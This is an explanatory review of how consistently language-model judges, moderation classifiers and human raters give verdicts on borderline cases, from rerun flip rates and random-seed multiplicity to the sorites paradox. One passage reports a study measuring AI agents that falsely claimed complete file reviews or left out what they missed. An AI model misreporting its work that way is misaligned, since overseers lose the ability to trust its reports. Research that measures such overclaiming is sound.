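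Yorke tested whether the changes were concentrated on close calls by measuring the size of GPT-4.1's preference in a third run and then checking how often the other two runs disagreed. The outcome changed for 43.4% of prompts with a preference of zero, 33.8% at half a point, 17.6% at one point, and about 5% above that. This is better evidence than Ayyagari's, which identified close calls by the flips themselves. But the third run comes from the same judge, so it shows that GPT-4.1 flips where its own preference is weak, not that the two answers are equally good. Some of the prompts have correct answers, so a weak preference could mean that GPT-4.1 failed to check the mathematics. Yorke acknowledges that real ambiguity and an unstable judge would produce the same pattern.

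Stability depended heavily on the instructions. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, two runs disagreed on 17.7–21.2% of prompts, depending on the other instructions, compared with 2.0–7.0% when it gave only a label. Written reasoning gives small numerical differences more chances to grow, since one changed word can alter the rest of the argument. But the label-only instructions also left out some of the judging steps, and under them GPT-4.1 called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. The additional ties may account for part of the extra stability.

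GPT-4.1 looks far steadier in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which gave four models the same moral scenarios repeatedly. The study scored the spread of each model's verdicts from 0 (all repeats agreed) to 1 (verdicts were spread evenly over the options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 averaged 0.055. A single flip rate for GPT-4.1 would therefore be misleading, because the rate depends so much on the task and the instructions. Variation across identical repeats does seem to be a loose guide to which verdicts are fragile. In all four models, the scenarios with more varied verdicts were also more likely to get a different verdict when the researchers altered the scenario or the way they asked about it, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49.

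### The models of 2026

Few studies have tested whether the frontier models of 2026 repeat their own answers, and most of those did so to check the judge in some other experiment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on all three passes in most of the 70 cases, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 did so in a minority. This suggests some progress, but choosing one step from a long list is a different task from answering yes or no. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra among others, found that its language-model judges changed 4.0–8.6% of their verdicts when given the same moderation cases again.

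In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review sets of files, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how the agents reported reviews that had missed some of the files. Opus classified each report as admitting the gap, leaving it out or falsely claiming to be complete. It judged 774 reports eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. For 43 of the other 69 reports, the verdicts were split between leaving out the gap and claiming completeness.

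That boundary looks vague, since a report can imply that it covers everything without saying so. But about 80% of the reports were in those two categories, so many of the flips would have occurred there anyway. Smyth and colleagues didn't have people judge which reports were unclear.

Totals can hide these reversals. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice to decide which to keep for a literature review. The runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%, which works out to a kappa of about 0.83. The first run alone kept 39 of these and the second alone kept 55, so the total kept rose by only 16. Yorke found the same kind of cancellation. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

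*BELLS-O* (2026) ran content-moderation systems five times and found that the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected responses from 13 models on two occasions. On the queries used both times, the models' refusal patterns differed by about 3 points on average. Neither figure measures how likely a particular post or request is to get a different answer next time, which matters when judging claims that a moderation system is stable.

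In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), the study closest to the problem of labelling harmful posts, models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers ran every combination of model and task design three times. Repeats of the same combination gave similar results, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations. For every model, agreement was highest between repeats, lower between task designs and lowest with the majority of human raters. These results suggest that changing a site's labelling procedure would cause many more reversals than rerunning the same one.

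In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about moral dilemmas without reasoning first, it leaned strongly towards "no", whether asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it. Huang notes that earlier research found this kind of bias to be stable when models answer repeatedly. A model could therefore give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still contradict itself when asked the opposite question.

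Testing whether flips cluster on borderline cases is easier when people, rather than the model, decide which cases are unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took this approach with texts that three people had coded. It treated a text as clear if two of the coders agreed and as ambiguous if they didn't, then compared 13 models with the third coder. In the studies where human coding was more reliable, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the ambiguous texts. These figures measure disagreement between judges, not how often a model reverses itself. A model could differ from the others on an ambiguous text and still give the same answer every time.

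## How much do moderation systems differ on the same borderline post?

A moderation model's verdict on a post can depend on chance in how the model was trained, even if the model gives the same verdict every time. To check for this, researchers train the same design several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the versions. The versions are often about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual posts, a phenomenon known in machine learning as predictive multiplicity.

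Suppose two classifiers each get 85 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right. They agree on every case if they make the same 15 mistakes, and disagree on 30 cases if they have no mistakes in common. A developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell these two situations apart.

### Forty versions of one classifier

The finding for toxic posts comes from *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared eight popular toxicity classifiers and picked the most accurate, which its makers had built by fine-tuning an older language model, RoBERTa (training it further for a particular task). They repeated the fine-tuning 40 times on the same dataset, ToxiGen, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that did worse than the published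 classifier. They repeated the procedure with the second-best classifier, which was trained on a dataset called Jigsaw.

| | ToxiGen classifier | Jigsaw classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Versions trained | 40 | 20 |
| Versions kept | 35 | 16 |
| Posts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The share of posts with any disagreement grows with the number of versions, just as a flip rate grows with the number of runs, so 34.2% and 23.9% aren't directly comparable. The last row better indicates what would happen if a site retrained its classifier once.

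On a typical contested post, about 14% of the versions gave one verdict and 86% gave the other, or roughly 5 versions against 30. This is an average, so the versions split more evenly on some posts, and on others only one version disagreed with the rest. Gomez and colleagues liken the overall result to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, which overstates the disagreement a little because a coin flip implies an even split.

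The test posts were also unusually hard. The published ToxiGen classifier labeled 83% of the ToxiGen posts correctly but only 58–68% of those in the other three collections, and 58% isn't much better than guessing. Ordinary traffic would probably produce less disagreement, because most of it isn't borderline. Even on ToxiGen, though, the versions disagreed on 28.6% of posts.

Disagreement varied with the group a post targeted. The ToxiGen versions disagreed on 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts and about 30% of posts attacking women or men. The Jigsaw versions disagreed on racist posts more than twice as often as on posts attacking women or men. Elsewhere the paper gives 38% for posts about race and 20% for posts about gender, which doesn't quite match either comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, whether a site protects a group depends more on chance for some groups than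 for others.

Two further collections included several people's labels for each post, which helps show whether the contested posts were borderline. The versions disagreed more on posts that had divided the annotators, although their training data didn't record those divisions. They also disagreed on some posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. A few annotators can agree on a borderline post by chance, but many of these posts were probably clear cases that some versions got wrong.

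Rerunning a single version would reveal almost none of this, because these classifiers don't sample their answers and each would nearly always give the same answer again. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't show that anyone gave the model a standard for the case, since the random seed used in training may have determined the answer.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Random seeds also change a model's individual answers outside moderation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a larger RoBERTa model with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points. But two versions trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Both were right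 on 82.4% and both were wrong on 12.3%.

The passages generally settle the BoolQ questions, so seeds can change verdicts even when a question isn't vague. Agreement varied a lot between tasks. Two versions agreed on 98.1% of film-review sentences when judging whether the sentiment was positive, but on only 67.6% of items in COPA, a small test of cause and effect, where accuracy was also unstable. Tasks with more training data tended to have more agreement, though the correlation was only 0.41.

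Toxicity classifiers are less accurate on contested posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three classifiers on posts that several people had rated, and found that they were about 80% accurate where the raters agreed and 55–58% accurate where they didn't. The overall accuracy of 69–70% doesn't show this difference. Retraining could change many of the contested verdicts, though these results don't show that it would.

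### Seven systems and 125 groups

A site that switches moderation suppliers changes much more than the random seed. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same constructed sentences to seven systems. These were two dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity. All seven are now old, and current systems may differ.

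Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases, often followed by an incitement to act. The full set, which also included positive and neutral sentences, had more than 1.3 million sentences. The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943.

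Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the systems' thresholds by comparing scores with yes-or-no verdicts, leaving out Perspective because it gives no verdicts. Mistral's service flagged a sentence when its score exceeded 0.629, and OpenAI's appeared to switch at 0.40. Mistral's higher threshold didn't necessarily make it more lenient, because the service gave most of the hateful sentences scores far above 0.629. A threshold means little unless we know how a system assigns scores, and these systems don't share a scale. The two services report confidence that a text breaks a rule, Perspective reports toxicity, and the general models gave ratings at the researchers' request.

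The general models had different thresholds for different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, however low the score, so their thresholds for those sentences were effectively zero. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, 0.5 for those about Asians, and above 0.6 for those with anti-Black slurs, though the last figure is uncertain because the model often refused to score sentences containing slurs. The two moderation services kept one threshold for all groups, but Fasching and Lelkes point out that bias can still enter through the scores.

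Some of the disagreement looks more like ambiguity than a difference in strictness. For sentences praising "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Mistral's service seems to treat any mention of certain groups as a sign of hate, while GPT-4o seems to respond to what the sentence says about them. Moving a threshold slightly wouldn't reconcile the two. Which groups hate speech can target is also vague. Scores varied more for groups defined by education or interests than for those defined by race or sexual orientation, perhaps because it is unclear whether an insult to "anti-vaxxers" counts as hate speech.

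Nobody rated how borderline the sentences were. Most were openly hostile, and the systems' scores diverged widely even on these, which many people would consider clear cases.

### One policy, read two ways

Giving every system the same written policy removes one source of disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* used a shared policy to test models that can read both text and images on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The full policy had 177 rules. The researchers had labelled the posts themselves, and each model had to choose one label per post, such as "porn", "sexual", "rude" or no moderation.

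Two open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, usually agreed when labeling 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. In many of their disagreements, Gemma called an image "sexual" that Qwen called "porn", or called a post "rude" that Qwen left alone.

The policy puts explicit sexual activity under "porn" and blurred or implied activity under "sexual", but it doesn't say how much blurring is enough. The rules the models cited also differed more when they disagreed on the label. The researchers asked each model to quote the rules behind its decision, and compared how often Gemma and Qwen cited each one. The rank correlation was 0.82 for posts they labeled the same and 0.58 for the rest. The models gave these justifications after their verdicts, so the rules they quoted may not be what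 produced the verdicts.

Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. They preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of the cases where Gemma labeled the post "sexual" and Qwen labeled it "porn". So although the boundary between these labels seems vague, the models may have disagreed there mostly because Qwen applied "porn" too freely. In the "rude" cases, by contrast, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, as we would expect if many of the posts really were borderline. The "rude" cases also matter more to the person posting, because one of the two verdicts leaves the post alone.

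The study also compared written rules with examples of past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash did about equally well with either, with an F1 score of 0.60 for rules and 0.59 for examples. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe posts caught. Fewer than 30 of the posts were unsafe, so small differences in score mean little. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. With Gemini, using examples cost 2.7 times as much as using rules because each request included dozens of earlier posts.

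The choice of examples affected how strict the models were. The ten models tested wrongly called safe posts "rude" 523 times when the researchers showed them typical examples of each label, and 1,247 times when the researchers showed them the past posts most similar to the one under review. A site that moderates by precedent therefore has to decide which precedents to show, and that decision can change which posts it flags.

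### Can a steady total hide changing verdicts?

*BELLS-O* found steady totals across its five runs but doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed. Its figures for 1,100 harmful requests allow a rough estimate.

If a system catches a request with probability *p*, that request adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total caught. It also adds 2*p*(1 − *p*) to the expected number of disagreements between two runs. So if requests waver independently, the expected number of disagreements is twice the variance of the total. Working back from the published intervals gives these estimates:

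| System | Average share caught | 95% interval across runs | Estimated disagreements between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | ±0.0 points | fewer than 1 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | ±0.1 points | about 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | ±0.3 points | about 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | ±0.6 points | about 57 |

Five runs can estimate variance only very roughly, and verdicts on different requests may not vary independently. Still, GPT-5.2 could plausibly reverse about 5% of its verdicts from one run to the next while its total changes by less than a point. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its default random sampling, and Granite Guardian on their own hardware at temperature zero. Granite Guardian's total was so steady that it probably reversed few verdicts, unless the reversals happened to cancel out.

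All of these requests were clearly harmful, because the researchers left out borderline ones. We expect more reversals on borderline requests, for the same reasons that identical runs give different answers near a threshold.

Equal totals hide much more disagreement when they come from different systems. PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both caught 92.9% of the harmful requests, but in the first run they disagreed on 91 of the 1,100: Ministral caught 46 that PolyGuard missed, and PolyGuard caught 45 that Ministral missed. The two systems must rank some requests differently, because if they differed only in their thresholds, the stricter one would have caught everything the other did.

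A system can also change while its name stays the same. The share of harmful requests that GPT-5.2 caught fell by 4.3 percentage points from a run about six months earlier, so at least 47 verdicts changed. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Over the same period, Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, went from flagging 16.0% of harmless requests to flagging 20.3%, most likely because its maker updated it.

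### When a random seed decides

When a classifier removes a post that most other versions of it would have kept, the person who posted it can't know this. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a removal is unfair even when it happens to be correct, because no rule produced it. People can discover the problem only by comparing several versions of the classifier, not by inspecting the one in use.

Unlike a judge who flips coins, a trained classifier will always treat two identical posts alike. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) therefore locates the arbitrariness earlier, in the choices developers make while designing the model. Developers can give reasons for some of those choices, such as the type of model or the data, but not for the random seed, as *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes.

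The obvious reply is that a line must be drawn somewhere. Many countries let people vote at 18, although judgment doesn't suddenly mature at that age and 17 or 19 would also be defensible. Bluesky's automated system labels an image "porn" when an image-recognition service gives sexual activity a score of at least 0.90, and a threshold of 0.89 would presumably work about as well. If either verdict on a borderline post is acceptable, its author can't complain merely because the other was possible.

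This is a good reply for borderline posts. But a voting age is public, so people who dislike it can argue for a different one. Nobody can state the line that results from a particular random seed, so nobody can argue for it. The reply also doesn't justify a classifier's errors on clear cases, since no line needed to run through them. And it doesn't explain why the outcome should depend on chance more often for posts about one group than for posts about another.

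A site could reduce the seed's influence by training several versions and taking a majority vote. If 30 of 35 versions would remove a post, a fresh set of 35 would almost certainly reach the same result. But if the split is 18 to 17, the vote is nearly as arbitrary as a single version's decision. The site could settle these close votes at random, which some philosophers have defended as fair. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) predicted that the public would consider this the least fair option and a human decision the fairest.

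Sending close votes to human moderators may not make the outcomes less arbitrary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether differences between models affect the decisions of people who use them. A moderator who sees the model's verdict first might approve it. One who judges the post independently would make the outcome less arbitrary only if their verdict depended less on chance than the model's.

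## Do people contradict themselves on borderline cases too?

Yes, and psychologists have measured how often. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple–fruit" and "bookends–furniture", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. About a month later, the students answered again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category on a ten-point scale, which gave a measure of which cases were borderline that was separate from the first group's answers.

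The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers in the second session. On items that were only moderately typical of a category, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. Over the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions, according to the summary in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019). The 12% includes the clear cases, so the rate for borderline items was higher.

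Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that the yes-share rose with typicality along the S-shaped curve that a variable threshold predicts. After an adjustment for differences between the category lists, the best fit was

yes-share = Φ(0.57 × typicality − 2.91)

This formula describes thresholds centred on 5.1, with a spread of about 1.75 points. An item rated 8 should get a yes from 95% of people, and an item rated 5 from 48%. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual yes-shares, accounting for 86% of their variation. The correlation was still 0.85 when Hampton kept only the 324 items that had really divided the students. Because the analysis pools everyone's answers, the spread includes both differences between people and individuals' changes of mind.

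For thirty-six items, the share of yes verdicts was far from what typicality predicted. People called whales and seals fish less often than predicted, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often. Hampton had 20 more students describe what was odd about each item. Unfamiliar things, and things that belonged "only technically speaking", tended to get more yes verdicts than predicted, while things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit, tended to get fewer. So people mostly judge by resemblance, but they also use what they know about what a thing really is. A moderator may do the same with a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, which resembles hate speech more than it belongs in that category.

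### Does a clearer question help?

Perhaps people reverse themselves because the question leaves out the purpose of the classification. Someone might count a television as furniture when furnishing a living room but not when planning the electrical sockets. If people imagine a different purpose each time they are asked, telling them the purpose should make their answers more consistent.

In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (2006), Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested this idea on three groups of 20 students. The students sorted 24 items in each of eight categories and repeated the task three to four weeks later. One group was given no purpose for the sorting. The second was given technical purposes, such as applying tax rules to furniture, and the third was given practical ones, such as setting up a department store's stock database.

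The purpose made almost no difference to overall consistency, which varied by only two percentage points across the three groups. Students gave the same answer on 90% of all items and on about 82% of those in the middle of the typicality scale. The experiment would very probably have detected a five-point improvement, though it could have missed a smaller one. In a second experiment, new students explained the scenario aloud before answering, to make sure they had understood it. Answers against the majority stayed at 17% for practical purposes and rose from 18% to 21% for technical ones.

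The department store was a partial exception. Students who sorted tools for its database were more consistent than those given no purpose (90% against 87%), and they agreed with each other more. They seem to have pictured a real shop's layout and asked which department would stock the item. If this carries over to moderation, giving moderators something definite to check may improve their consistency more than explaining the aim of a rule.

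Another possible remedy is to let people say they are unsure. In *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012), 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half had to choose true or false, and the other half could also answer that they weren't 100% sure. On general knowledge, the extra option raised consistency from 82% to 90%. On category statements, it made no difference (82% without it, 81% with it).

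The students could apparently tell when they didn't know a fact, and said so both times. But deciding whether an olive is *definitely* a fruit is no easier than deciding whether it is a fruit. The unsure option replaces one threshold with two, and each can vary as much as the original did. An "unsure" button for moderators might therefore change which cases they reverse themselves on without reducing the number of reversals.

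### Changing criteria and changing reasons

Verheyen and colleagues asked whether people change only how strict they are or also which criterion they use. For example, people who judge sports by competitiveness are more likely to include chess than people who judge them by physical effort. Sixty students judged 132 mostly borderline pairs of an item and a category twice, about a month apart. Counting changes to or from "unknown", they changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as sports, and 19% for improvised ones such as "things you rescue from a burning house". Only eight items drew no reversals, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as goldfish for fish.

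The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorted each set of answers into one of two groups with different criteria, while allowing some people in each group to be stricter than others. In the second session, 73% of the students landed in a different group for at least one of the six categories. This looks like the switching between two senses of a word that would produce a plateau instead of a smooth curve. Switching may be less common for other categories, because Verheyen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that had shown two criteria in earlier work. A few noisy answers could also put a student in the wrong group, though most of those who switched clearly fitted one group in the first session and the other in the second.

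*The construction of categorization judgments* (Koriat and Sorka, 2015) reports the human experiment most like repeated runs of a model. Thirty-three students judged the same 100 pairs seven times, four times in one session and three times a week later. Their later answers matched their first answer 89% of the time. They were more confident about the pairs they answered the same way all seven times, with an average confidence of 90 out of 100, compared with 72 for the rest.

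Koriat and Sorka suggest that people work out an answer each time rather than look up a stored one. Asked whether an egg is an animal, a person recalls a few considerations, perhaps that strict vegans won't eat eggs or that an egg can't breathe, and goes with the majority. Suppose 70% of the considerations a person might recall favour yes, and they recall seven at random. The majority will favour yes about 87% of the time, and two separate attempts will give opposite verdicts about 22% of the time, even though the stock of considerations stays the same. Something similar may have happened in the language models that gave contradictory answers to legal questions, weighting the arguments differently each time.

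Students tended to repeat their own answers on the same pairs on which they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.81. By contrast, the three models that answered the legal questions were mostly unstable on different questions from each other. Some of this contrast arises because averaging over 33 people smooths out individual quirks. But it also suggests that people from similar backgrounds find the same cases borderline, and that models may not.

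### The same annotators two weeks later

Annotators who label text for machine learning usually see each item only once. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether they would give the same label again. Even on a matter of taste, such as the best flavour of ice cream, each person should give the same answer a week later. Such checks are rare. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

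They then ran their own check, in which sixteen American crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
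|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so the reversals didn't come from just a few careless people. On offensive language, which had two possible labels, the annotators reversed themselves about as often as someone who guessed on half of the items and gave the same answer both times on the rest. But the researchers had picked all of these items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the 74% applies to hard cases. People labelling ordinary posts would probably reverse themselves much less.

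The gap between the two columns shows how much people's leanings differ. Suppose each person has a fixed probability *p* of calling a particular text offensive, and the average of these probabilities is *m*. One person's two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the answers of two people picked at random differ with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). Averaged over everyone, the difference works out as

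self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of *p*

For offensive language, two annotators disagreed on 31.7% of the texts, while a single annotator asked twice gave different answers on 25.6%. Most of the apparent disagreement between people would therefore have appeared even if everyone had had the same leanings. The gap of 6.1 percentage points implies that a person's probability of calling a text offensive typically lies about 17 points from the average for that text.

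Unlike the crowdworkers who judged tweets, the students who sorted furniture and fruit for Hampton, Dubois and Yeh seem to have had fairly settled views that differed from one student to another. In the middle of the typicality scale, about 35% of answers went against the majority, which means that two students would disagree on up to 45% of those items. Yet each student changed only about 18% of their own answers when asked again. People may have firmer opinions about whether a television is furniture than about whether a tweet is offensive, or they may find it easier to remember their earlier answers to short word pairs. The crowdworkers may also have paid less attention.

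### Four kinds of disagreement

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain why annotators disagree. They proposed a matrix with four cells:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is consistent | Different perspectives | Straightforward case |
| Each person is inconsistent | Ambiguous or difficult case, or poor labelling | Systematic errors or changed values |

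If half the annotators always call a joke offensive and the other half never do, they probably have different standards. If each annotator's answer changes from one time to the next, the joke itself may be unclear. This distinction would be useful to a site because a more precise rule might help with unclear cases but can't make people with different values agree.

To test the matrix, two researchers labelled each item as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, settling their disagreements in discussion with a third. The labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. But the two researchers could hardly agree on the labels, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the test would probably have failed even if the matrix was right, and the result doesn't refute it. Still, without a significant relationship, an annotator's wavering can't be taken as proof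 of ambiguity, since inattention would produce the same pattern.

Contrary to another of the researchers' expectations, people were no more consistent with themselves on the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, than on the two linguistic ones. Sentiment had the lowest self-agreement of the four.

Almost no items should fall in the cell where people agree with each other but not with themselves. If people's leanings stay fixed and they answer independently, they can't on average agree with others more than with themselves, because the variance in their leanings can't be negative. Yet about 9% of the items fell in this cell. With only 16 annotators, some would fall there by chance, and the number also depends on where the researchers drew the lines between high and low agreement. Everyone's opinion could also shift at once, as Abercrombie and colleagues suggest might have happened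 after #MeToo, but two weeks is a short time for that.

### How well do hate-speech raters agree?

Training and clear definitions don't remove disagreement between raters. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using definitions based on Twitter's own policy. Three people labelled each tweet. Their agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish across the eight languages.

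These differences may come from the raters rather than the language. A sample of English tweets scored 0.42, while a sample from the United States, also mostly in English, scored 0.64. Each sample had its own three raters, so one unusually strict or lenient rater could have made a large difference.

Only about 0.3% of the tweets were hateful, so the overall kappa mostly reflects how well raters agreed on which tweets were offensive and which were neutral. Tonneau and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the more extreme forms of hate speech, as we would expect if disagreements cluster around borderline cases. They didn't ask raters to label the same tweets twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from raters who would have given a different label the second time.

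Datasets usually keep only the majority label, which hides these disagreements. Abercrombie and colleagues cite the computational linguist Barbara Plank, among others, for a different approach, which treats the variation in people's labels as information. On many tasks several points of view may be equally valid, and a majority vote discards the less common ones. For example, if a dataset records only "harmful" for a post, its users can't tell whether two out of three people chose that label or all three did.

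That seems right, but a split vote is better evidence about the post than about the people who voted. Suppose three raters each have an 85% chance of calling a post offensive, which would make them about as consistent as the crowdworkers. They will split two to one on 38% of such posts, even though they all have the same perspective. Anyone who wants to preserve a minority view should first ask the dissenting rater again, preferably more than once. The share of yes votes is useful whether a split comes from differing perspectives or from chance, and researchers can also use it as a target for a model's confidence.

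### What would a fair comparison with models require?

The crowdworkers changed about 26% of their labels for offensive language, and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 2.4% of its labels on news comments. The crowdworkers' texts were selected for being difficult, while most of the news comments were clear cases, so these rates don't show that the model is ten times as consistent. A fair comparison would use the same items for both, including some clear ones, with the same answer options and number of repeats.

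Memory can make people look more consistent than they would otherwise be. Someone who remembers calling a joke offensive may repeat the label without thinking about the joke again, while a model normally starts each run with no record of the last one. Researchers can tell people to judge afresh, as Hampton, Dubois and Yeh did, or ask them afterwards whether they tried to recall their earlier answers, as in *The Rumsfeld Effect*. They can also leave a longer gap between judgments. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that consistency fell as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. Fading memory could explain this, but so could people changing their minds, since a longer gap gives them more time to do so.

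People also get tired and misclick. The clear cases give a rough estimate of how often this happens, since someone who calls a death threat harmless has probably made a mistake. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the rater missed any. Such checks catch people who have stopped reading, but a rater could pass them all and still rush the difficult tweets. Models also make mistakes, such as answering in the wrong format, which researchers should count separately from changes of verdict.

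For a fair comparison, the runs must also be equally independent. People usually judge a long list in one sitting and see it in a different order the second time, so earlier items may influence each verdict. Sending a model the same request in a fresh conversation removes that influence, so comparing people's retests with a model's identical reruns favours the model. The closest equivalent to a human retest is to give the model a batch of posts in a new order. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, reordering reversed far more verdicts than numerical noise did.

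Finally, a model's rate of self-contradiction should be compared with how often people contradict themselves. Data on how often people disagree with each other is easier to find, because most datasets have several people rate each item but nobody rate it twice. But that rate is usually higher, so comparing against it makes the model look better.

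## Is there a correct verdict on a borderline case?

If a judge calls an image explicit on Monday and not explicit on Tuesday, we can conclude that the judge was wrong on one of those days only if the image has a correct verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases have one. Much of the disagreement concerns the sorites paradox, which Eubulides of Miletus devised in the 4th century BCE and which is named after the Greek word for "heap". The puzzle is how a heap can ever stop being a heap as grains are taken away, if taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else.

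### From a blur to an explicit photograph

The puzzle works just as well with pictures. Take a photograph that shows sexual activity and blur it until only a smudge of colour remains. Call the smudge picture 0. Then sharpen it in 1,000 barely noticeable steps, so that picture 1,000 is the original photograph. The argument runs:

1. Picture 0 is not explicit.
2. If any picture in the series is not explicit, the next one isn't explicit either.
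3. Therefore, picture 1,000 is not explicit.

Line 1 is plainly true and line 3 is plainly false, yet line 3 seems to follow. Applying line 2, the small-step premise, takes us from picture 0 to picture 1, then to picture 2, and after 1,000 applications to the original photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* also gives a version that replaces line 2 with a long list of claims, such as "if picture 0 is not explicit, then picture 1 isn't". That version needs only the elementary rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B".

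The small-step premise is appealing because vague words seem to tolerate tiny differences. If two pictures look almost identical, it seems odd to call only one explicit. In standard logic, rejecting the premise means accepting that some picture in the series is not explicit although the next one is.

In *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, Minyao Huang (2012) asked forty native English speakers to pick out, for example, the withered leaves from a series that changed gradually from fresh to withered. They stopped applying the word around the borderline area, but differed on exactly where. Huang had shuffled the pictures, so nobody had to separate two neighbours while looking at them in order, which is when the premise is most tempting. The fact that everyone draws a line doesn't show that any of the lines is correct.

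### A line nobody can find

Epistemicists treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance. They reject the small-step premise and accept that there is a last picture that is not explicit. They think it could be picture 612, for example, but that we can't know which one it is.

In a survey chapter on vagueness, J. R. G. Williams sets out the philosopher Timothy Williamson's attempt to explain why this ignorance can't be cured. Suppose the line falls just after picture 612, and someone correctly believes that picture 613 is explicit. The position of the line depends on how everybody uses the word "explicit". If people had used it slightly differently, the line might have fallen after picture 615, and the same person would have held the same belief and been wrong. The belief is therefore true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Studying the picture more closely won't help, because the luck is in how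 people use the word.

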